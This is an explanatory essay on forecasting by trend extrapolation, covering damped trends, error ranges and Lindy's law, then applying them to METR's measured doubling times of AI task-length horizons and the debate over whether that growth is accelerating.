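Agreement between two methods is also weak evidence that either is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend the fall in costs over time with forecasts that tie costs to cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size. A second method is useful in a test only if it can fail in a different way from the first, which is one reason to include the no-change rule.

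### Damped trends

The census and electricity projections that held growth constant mostly came out too high. A simple correction is to shrink the projected growth rate by a fixed factor at each step. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, built this into exponential smoothing, a family of methods that estimate the current level and trend by giving recent data more weight. They applied the factor to a trend in absolute amounts, but the same method damps the growth rate when applied to the logarithms of a series.

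If the latest logarithmic growth rate is g and the damping factor is φ, the rates for the following years are gφ, gφ², gφ³ and so on. They add up to

gφ/(1 − φ).

With g = 0.10 and φ = 0.9, the yearly additions are 0.09, 0.081, 0.0729 and so on, which sum toward 0.9. The projection again follows a Gompertz curve, in yearly steps, and the quantity never grows beyond e^0.9 (about 2.5) times its present size.

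| Damping factor | Size after 10 years | Size after 20 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 2.7 | 7.4 | none |
| 0.98 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 134 |
| 0.95 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The choice of factor hardly affects projections a few years ahead, but it almost entirely determines the ceiling, so the ceiling shouldn't be read as a forecast. Forecasters usually choose the factor that would have predicted past data best.

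Damping growth by a factor of 0.9 per decade reduces the average error in the census test from 7.5% to 4.6%. The six overshoots become four small overshoots and two small undershoots. The projection from 1940 gets worse, 17% too low instead of 16%, because the baby boom then sped up growth. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of damping, since the factor was not chosen from data before 1880.

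The largest tests of damping come from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run since 1982. The organizers collect series from business, economics and demography, hold back the end of each one, and score how well different methods forecast it. The first large competition had 1,001 series, with six years held back from yearly series, eight quarters from quarterly ones and 18 months from monthly ones. Gardner and McKenzie later ran their damped method on the same data. Its average error was 16.2%, compared with 18.1% without damping. The errors were nearly equal one step ahead, at 8.3% and 8.7%, but 18 steps ahead they were 21.7% and 24.8%.

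The third competition, M3, had 3,003 series. The Theta method did best, and it is also a form of damping because it projects half of the past trend. *The Optimised Theta Method* reports errors as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual value.

| Method | Error, all M3 series | Error, yearly series |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.58 | 17.88 |
| Undamped linear trend | 15.15 | 19.55 |
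| Damped trend | 13.52 | 17.15 |
| Theta | 13.09 | 16.73 |

On the yearly series, extending the trend in full gave worse forecasts than assuming no change, but extending a damped trend gave slightly better ones.

The M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018, had 100,000 series. Castle and colleagues list "dampen trends/growth rates" first among the principles they think it supports. They also tested a simple method that halves the average past growth rate and corrects slightly for the latest error. Its combined score was 0.865, the same as their much more elaborate competition entry, on a scale where the no-change benchmark scores 1 and lower is better. A 1977 projection that halved the old 7% growth rate of American electricity sales to 3.5% would have been only 12% too high for 1987.

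Newer methods are not much more accurate than these rules. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tests Google's TimesFM-2.5, a neural network trained in advance on many series, on 1,000 monthly series from M4. TimesFM-2.5 scored 0.864, compared with 0.867 for an average of three classical statistical methods and 0.926 for Theta alone (lower is better).

*Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) suggests that damping succeeds because fitting the method usually selects one of its special cases, such as a full trend or no trend, which lets it adapt to many kinds of series. Gardner's 2006 review found that using damping on every series was hard to beat, even with procedures that picked a separate method for each.

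Damping makes forecasts less accurate when growth is strong and steady. Most of the yearly series in the first competition had strong trends, and Gardner and McKenzie's fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of them. On a sample of these series, damped and undamped forecasts were about equally accurate. Rudolf Lewandowski's commercial system damped every series by an amount that depended on how noisy the series was. It did well on typical series but made some extremely large errors, because its forecasts fell far short when a strong trend continued. Gardner's review also describes 261 telecommunications series with consistent downward trends, on which a method that kept the trend did best.

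The competitions also provide little evidence about fast growth over long periods. Castle and colleagues could simulate series like M4's yearly ones using growth of about 3% a year and random changes of 6% or more, and M4's yearly forecasts went only six years ahead. Noise in such data is easily mistaken for a trend. Evidence on technology costs is more relevant to a quantity that has grown 40% a year for two decades.

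### A range from past errors

A single projected number gives no idea of how wrong it could be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive a range from a simple model and test it on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They treat the logarithm of a cost, y, as a random walk with drift,

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with typical size K. A shock is permanent in this model. If a price falls unusually far one year, the next year's change starts from the lower price. The same equation works for a growing quantity, with a positive μ.

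The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it over a horizon of τ years. The error then has two sources. The new shocks add up, and because they are independent their variance is τK². The estimate of μ is also wrong, with variance K²/m, and extending it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². The total variance is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The table below compares the two sources over a ten-year horizon. Its last column shows the factor by which the real value would typically be above or below the projection, using K = 0.15, the value for solar panels.

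| Window | From new shocks (τ) | From the growth rate (τ²/m) | Total | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 | 20 | 30 | 2.3 |
| 20 years | 10 | 5 | 15 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.6 |

Going from five years of data to twenty halves the variance, from 30 to 15. More data can't bring it below 10, because future shocks are unpredictable. Future shocks and error in the estimated growth rate contribute equally when the horizon is as long as the data window, and beyond that the growth rate error contributes more. Five yearly changes also give a poor estimate of K. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the total variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises it from 30 to 60 for the five-year window but only from 15 to 16.8 for the twenty-year one.

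Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from every possible date in each series, using the previous five yearly changes. The squared errors of these 6,391 forecasts grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. Doubling the squared error makes the range about 1.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale.

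Their errors did not shrink as the M competition results would suggest. They found no significant tendency for progress to fall short of the trend up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this. Longer windows of past data, up to 16 years, also gave better forecasts, as expected if the growth rate stays roughly constant. Forecasts of technology costs therefore seem to need little damping for the first decade, unlike forecasts of national incomes.

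One weakness of Farmer and Lafond's test is its choice of technologies. They started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. They report that removing other parts of the data made little difference, but the errors for a newly chosen technology are probably somewhat larger than the errors they found.

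The forecast for solar panels used 33 yearly price changes up to 2013, when panels cost 82 cents per watt and prices had been falling by about 10% a year. Its central estimate for 2030 is about 15 cents per watt, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20, all in 2013 dollars. It gives about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With a range this wide, a decision that works at both 5 and 50 cents is much safer than one that depends on a price of 15 cents.

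A range of this kind covers ordinary noise and uncertainty in a constant growth rate, but it covers a trend break only if the data behind it include breaks of that size. Suppose an electricity forecaster had 20 years of growth averaging 7% a year, with yearly shocks of 3 points. The formula gives a typical ten-year error of 12%, or about 16% with Farmer and Lafond's correction for autocorrelation. Growth of 2.3% a year, the actual rate from 1977 to 1987, would have fallen short of the projection by almost three times the larger error.

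This is why past forecast errors are a better source for a range than the scatter of points around a fitted curve. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which ranges from fitted curves were too narrow. In 1992 NERC gave an 80% chance that peak demand would grow by between 0.7% and 2.9% a year over the following decade. Hudson doubted this, noting that demand would fall outside the range if it grew at the 4% a year NERC had projected about ten years earlier. The range extended about 1.1 percentage points either side of its middle, while the 1977 forecast had missed by more than 3. Electricity sales grew by about 2.3% a year in the 1990s, inside the range. One success is weak support, because an 80% range should contain the outcome four times out of five. Castle and colleagues widened their ranges until about the right share of held-back values fell inside.

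### How long a trend lasts

People often object to a steep projection by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. This is true of any quantity with a limit, but it doesn't tell us when growth will slow. Scott Alexander makes this argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), with examples of forecasters who expected a bend too early. The *World Energy Outlook* projected year after year that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would flatten out. The NERC fan shows the opposite error, in which forecasters kept projecting a trend after it had stopped.

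Alexander's first advice is to study what drives the trend. For someone who knows nothing about the causes, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The reasoning is that an observer has no grounds for thinking that they arrived especially early or late in the trend's life. Suppose the moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in that life, and the trend is a years old. The chance that it ends within the next x years is then

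x/(a + x).

The chance that a trend of age a ends within x more years is one half when x equals a, so the median remaining life is the trend's present age. Alexander dates the start of rapid AI progress to about seven years ago, which gives a chance of 2/(2 + 7), or 22%, that it ends within two years.

The rule is much less precise than its one-line form suggests. For a trend that is seven years old, the middle 50% of outcomes ranges from 2.3 to 21 more years, and the middle 95% from about two months to 273 years. The mean remaining life is infinite, so "on average" can only refer to the median.

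The answer also depends on when the trend began, and Alexander admits his starting date is somewhat arbitrary. The chance that the trend ends within two years falls to 12.5% if it is 14 years old and rises to 33% if it is four years old.

A more serious objection is that people do not look at trends at random moments. They notice a trend once it has become impressive, which may be when it is close to ending, and the rule then overstates how much longer it will last. Lincoln's growth law was 70 years old in 1860, so under the rule it had a 12.5% chance of ending within a decade, and it did. But famous broken trends cannot show that the rule fails, because they are famous because they broke. Testing the rule would take a list of trends chosen without knowing how they ended, and Alexander does not offer one.

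The rule also doesn't account for the quantity's size. A quantity that has doubled every three months for two years has grown 256-fold, and two more years would multiply it by 256 again. A known bound should therefore override the rule, which Alexander offers only for cases of real ignorance.

Those who prefer S-curves can fairly reply that a projection with no bend also assumes something about when growth ends, namely after the horizon, and can mislead people who plan around it. But fitting an S-curve to data from before the bend does not solve this, because such data hardly constrain the ceiling, as Pearl and Reed found. It is more honest to state a horizon and give a probability that the trend breaks before then.

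Combining the two ideas gives a damped trend, with less damping for older trends. If growth stops completely when the trend ends, the expected growth rate x years from now is g × a/(a + x), where g is today's rate and a is the trend's age in years. For example, a 20-year-old trend growing at 0.10 a year on the logarithmic scale is expected to add 0.81 over ten years and 1.39 over twenty, which means growth by factors of 2.3 and 4.0. Constant growth would add 1.0 and 2.0, or factors of 2.7 and 7.4. If the end of the trend only halves the growth rate, the damping should be half as large.

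### Judging someone else's projection

These questions take a few minutes each, and a reader can answer most of them without the original data.

- Does the person present it as a forecast, or only as what follows if the pattern continues?
- Do the data measure the same thing throughout, and is it a total or a flow?
- How many doublings do the data cover, and how many more does the projection add?
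- Has the growth rate been rising, falling or steady over a long window?
- What would the same method have projected five and ten years ago, and were the errors all on one side?
- Does it beat assuming no change, and assuming a constant growth rate, on data held back from the fit?
- Is there a range, and does it come from past forecast errors or only from the fit?
- What keeps the growth going, and which limit would the projection reach first?
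- Does the forecaster gain from a high or a low number?

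## A current case: the length of tasks AI systems can complete

Many projections of AI progress now rest on a single doubling time, estimated by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the time horizon would reach a month of full-time human work in about 2030.

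### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects tasks that a program can score automatically, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Skilled engineers do the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks and note that for 29% of them METR had to use an expert's estimate because it had no usable timings. Each model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

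ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t,

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, α measures the model's ability, and β measures how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. A model with α = 4 and β = 0.8 therefore has a time horizon of 2⁵, or 32 minutes. It has a 31% chance on a 64-minute task, and its chance reaches 80% only for tasks of about 10 minutes.

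A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish much faster. To get the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the time horizon against the release date, using only models that were the best available when they came out, and fits a straight line.

### Three windows, three doubling times

METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-measured 14 models. The estimated doubling time depended on both the time window and the tasks used.

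| Window | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row hardly changes because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lowering the early values and raising the late ones makes the line steeper. This is another example of the problem of changing definitions, and METR addressed it by re-measuring old models on the new tasks instead of joining the two series.

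*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. METR had changed the tasks again, adding much longer and more open-ended ones, so the small difference from the 4.3 months (131 days) measured since 2023 is weak evidence of a further speed-up.

### The seven-month rate against later models

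The first projection can be tested on models that METR had not yet seen. In early 2025 the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about an hour. In its original report, METR gave a doubling time of seven months as its main result, but also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. The table projects from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to two later Anthropic models.

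| Model | No change | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 1 hour | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1 hour | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The seven-month projection falls below the measured range for both models, while the four-month projection falls inside it but is still too low. This suggests that even a four-month doubling time was too long, but the two results aren't independent because the models were tested on largely the same tasks.

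*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast of this growth and its later revision. In January 2026, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, suspected that growth had sped up and raised the forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra then guessed that the year would end above 100 hours, if time horizons that long could still be measured.

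Cotra had seen that the rate might have changed but adjusted the forecast too little. Starting from five hours and projecting 13 months ahead gives 18 hours at the seven-month doubling time, 41 at the rate since 2023 and 109 at the rate since 2024. The 24-hour forecast was much closer to 18 hours than to the other two figures. A range from 18 to 109 hours would have been wide, but it would have included Cotra's revised guess.

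Forecasts of this series have also been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, included a super-exponential curve. According to a commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that curve put the time horizon for 80% success at four hours by the end of 2025, almost six times METR's figure of 42 minutes for Opus 4.5. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonable arguments that the 50% time horizon could reach eight hours by August 2025, when it was actually 2 hours 17 minutes. Expecting a sharp acceleration therefore led to errors in 2025, as relying on the long-run average did in early 2026.

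### Constant, broken or shrinking doubling times

Forecasters mainly use three kinds of curve for this series. The first has a constant doubling time. The second has a doubling time of about seven months until some point in 2024 and about four months or less since then. The change falls near the September 2024 release of OpenAI's o1, the first widely used model trained to reason step by step before answering. In the third, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before.

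Call the length of the next doubling T₁ and the share d. The doublings then take T₁, T₁(1 − d), T₁(1 − d)² and so on. Adding up the first N of them gives

T₁·(1 − (1 − d)^N)/d.

As N grows, (1 − d)^N shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into a time of T₁/d. With a first doubling of 3.6 months and d = 10%, the time horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. This is hyperbolic growth with a growth order of about 1.15. If each doubling takes longer than the last, d is negative and the total time grows without limit.

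| Each doubling compared with the one before | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 3.1-fold | 8-fold | 41-fold | 57 months |
| The same | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 102-fold | 36 months |
| 10% shorter | 3.3-fold | 14-fold | 1,400-fold | 23 months |

After six months the three rows differ by less than 10%, but after two years the highest is more than 30 times the lowest. The date when the projection reaches infinity is even more sensitive to d. It is 72 months away if d is 5% and 18 months away if d is 20%.

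Measuring d is very hard. Shortening a 3.6-month doubling by 10% changes it by only 11 days, while the 95% error range of a single time horizon has usually been a factor of about two in each direction, which is a whole doubling, or 3.6 months. With errors of this size, the formula given earlier implies that it takes about eight doublings to detect a growth order of 1.15. There were seven or eight doublings between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The record since 2019 contains about twice as many, but it includes the break of 2024, and a break can look like steadily shrinking doubling times.

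### What the reanalyses found

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) refits METR's data with a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to a constant doubling time, a quadratic and a power law allow growth to accelerate, and an S-curve levels off. All four fit the data about equally well.

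| Form | One-month time horizon | 125-year time horizon | 95% range for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never | |

The forecasts from the constant and quadratic forms are 10 months apart for tasks that take one month of work and 31 months apart for tasks that take 125 years, a threshold some forecasters use for an AI that could fully automate coding. The power law form allowed growth to either speed up or slow down, and the fitted curve sped up. Moss also tried a form that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from Moss's starting assumption.

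Someone involved in METR's work replied that the data go back to 2019 and guessed that only a constant rate or slight acceleration would fit the whole period. Moss added the older models and still found little difference in fit, but the data also showed a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well. Moss had not tried the two-rate form, which seems the most natural explanation for the kink.

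Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data support a coming plateau as strongly as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models up to November 2025 and found that its inflection point, where growth is fastest in absolute terms, was 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

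That comparison favors the S-curve more than it should. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so a few recent models with long time horizons dominate the result, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms of the time horizons. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, which helps it fit. However, it does imply a clear ceiling. Its inflection point is at half the ceiling and falls in mid-2025, when the best models had time horizons of about 100 minutes, so the ceiling is a little over three hours. Opus 4.5 passed that in the month their data ends, and Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours the day after they finished the paper.

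Their other model is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. Growth looks exponential as long as a new technology takes off when an old one levels off. They place the inflection points in November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning, and project a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 gives no sign of such a plateau. But their general argument still holds, because exponential growth that depends on successive breakthroughs continues only if the breakthroughs do. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a milder slowdown for a similar reason. Developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, from a small base, and they cannot keep that up once it takes a large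 share of their computing budget.

### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) looks at the times humans take to complete the tasks, which Moss had not examined. METR treats these times as exact, although it often has only a few timings per task and leaves out failed attempts. Allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were much less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual engineers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

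Multiplying every human completion time by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, just as always missing the same share of a count doesn't. It also has a limited effect on projections. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves every future date by 4.3 months, however far ahead the date is.

The factor would not cancel if it changed with the length of the task, and the data are weakest for long tasks. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In a reply to Moss, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. If the long tasks really take half as long as METR assumes, growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would be 6.7 doublings instead of 7.7, and the average doubling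 time over those 35 months would be 5.2 months instead of 4.5. ErnestScribbler points out another possible bias, that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, but this can't be tested with the public data.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether multiplying task length by the same factor always takes the same gain in ability. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models and compared it with the time humans need. Difficulty rose steadily with length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years needed little extra ability. They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted ability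 directly, after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's published chart. They warn that the relationship between difficulty and length could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those METR has tested, and a straight-line fit would not reveal it.

### What a time horizon leaves out

There is also doubt about what time horizons mean, not only about how fast they grow. METR has published a list of the measure's limitations, written by one of the main researchers behind the original paper. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the researcher had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Time horizons in mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's tasks are well defined and self-contained, while most work that lasts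 months involves other people. A model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks cannot take over all two-hour tasks, since some need a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the time horizon also does not double the amount of work that a company can automate.

The measure also depends more on METR's choices as models become able to complete most of its tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes completed 14 of the 19 tasks that METR expected to take people longer than eight hours. If a model completes nearly every task in a test, the test can show that its time horizon is long but can't measure it precisely.

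Supporters of the trend sometimes answer that time horizons in other fields grow in a similar way. A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, replies that those measures share METR's weaknesses, such as guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that developers train their models hard on all of them. This is a fair reason not to count them as independent confirmation. The November update partly addressed the complaint about realism. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Time horizons on checkable software tasks can therefore keep doubling while models lag on work that needs judgment, so projecting those time horizons tells us little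 about progress on such work.

### The case for eventual super-exponential growth

An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because an AI that could do everything a person can do would complete tasks of any length that people can complete. If such an AI is possible, the doubling time must shorten at some point, since a time horizon that keeps doubling at a constant rate always stays finite. The METR researcher who listed the measure's limits calls this a good argument.

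Cotra gives a reason to expect it fairly soon. People can rarely split a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but they routinely split a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size by dividing them, with some copies planning and others doing the parts. Cotra doubts this will work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

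Another argument is that a fixed 50% success rate becomes a harder standard relative to human performance as tasks get longer, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models with people instead and concludes that METR's trend understates progress. Its estimate of when models match people on software tasks moves from early to late 2026 if the human comparison group is stronger, so the result depends heavily on the human data, which are the weakest part of the series.

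The main objection is that this argument doesn't show when doublings will shorten. They must do so eventually, but that could be next year or in twenty years, and the curve in *AI 2027* is based on the assumption that they were already shortening in 2025. The METR researcher notes that a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures group has a setting for how quickly doublings shorten. Changing that setting alone moves the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050. The data hardly constrain the setting, so the predicted date mostly reflects the forecaster's assumption.

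### Signs of acceleration elsewhere

If AI progress is speeding up, other measures should show it too. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In December 2025 it fitted two straight lines to the best scores over time and found that the scores had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. This supports a break in 2024 without relying on human working times. But a single break does not show that growth is still accelerating. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best scores had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its December 2025 estimate.

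Pretraining loss shows a very different trend. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and a colleague at METR fitted two lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

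The steep line covers only about nine months and one company. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, the break is a one-time catch-up, like the Internet traffic spurt of 1995 and 1996. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Two years of delayed work can explain that only if the old rate was unusually slow, which is what gw claims. More models from OpenAI should settle the question, because improvement should slow again if this was a catch-up.

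The loss also does not translate directly into task length. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives Anthropic's own loss curve, explains that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining and teaches models to solve problems and write code. METR has noted that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows the break that appears in the loss, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output, so a model that predicts text better does not always gain as much from working longer on a problem.

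The most direct evidence for continuing acceleration is that AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic removed from the public version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found progress to be about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably caused most of the gain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

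The calculation assumes that the speed-up compounds, meaning that faster progress itself produces a further speed-up. A single doubling of a company's rate of progress doesn't show this, because it fits the two-rate form as well as it fits shrinking doublings. We would need to see at least one more change in the rate to detect compounding. Still, the feedback gives a reason to expect shrinking doublings. The *AI 2027* curve lacked that reason in 2025, so the shrinking form deserves more weight now than it did then.

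### The projection written out

A projection from the November 2026 figures should give multiples of the current time horizon, because the growth rate is better known than the horizon itself. The table includes a return to the old seven-month doubling time, which would follow if the current faster pace were temporary.

| Form | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
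| Return to doubling every 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 102-fold |
| Doubling every 2.9 months, the rate since 2024 in the January data | 4.2-fold | 17-fold | about 300-fold |
| 3.6 months, each doubling 10% shorter | 3.3-fold | 14-fold | 1,400-fold |

A reasonable forecast is about threefold growth by the end of May 2027, with a range from 1.8 to 4.2, and about tenfold by the end of November, with a range from 3 to 17. The two-year column runs from 11 to 1,400, which is too wide for most plans. These ranges describe the underlying growth. A single measurement could be off by another factor of two, so a model that scores anywhere from today's level to eight times that level next May would not contradict the forecast. The forecast also assumes that growth continues. Under Lindy's law, the faster pace has roughly a 30% chance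 of ending within a year if it began in 2024.

A change in the doubling time, measured on a fixed set of tasks, would help distinguish these projections. A year from now, the next doubling would take 2.4 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, 3.6 months if the doubling time is constant, and 4.8 months if each doubling is 10% longer. If several record-setting models in a row implied a doubling time near one of these values, that would justify dropping the other two. METR can make this comparison only if it has enough tasks that the best models still fail and that humans have been timed on.
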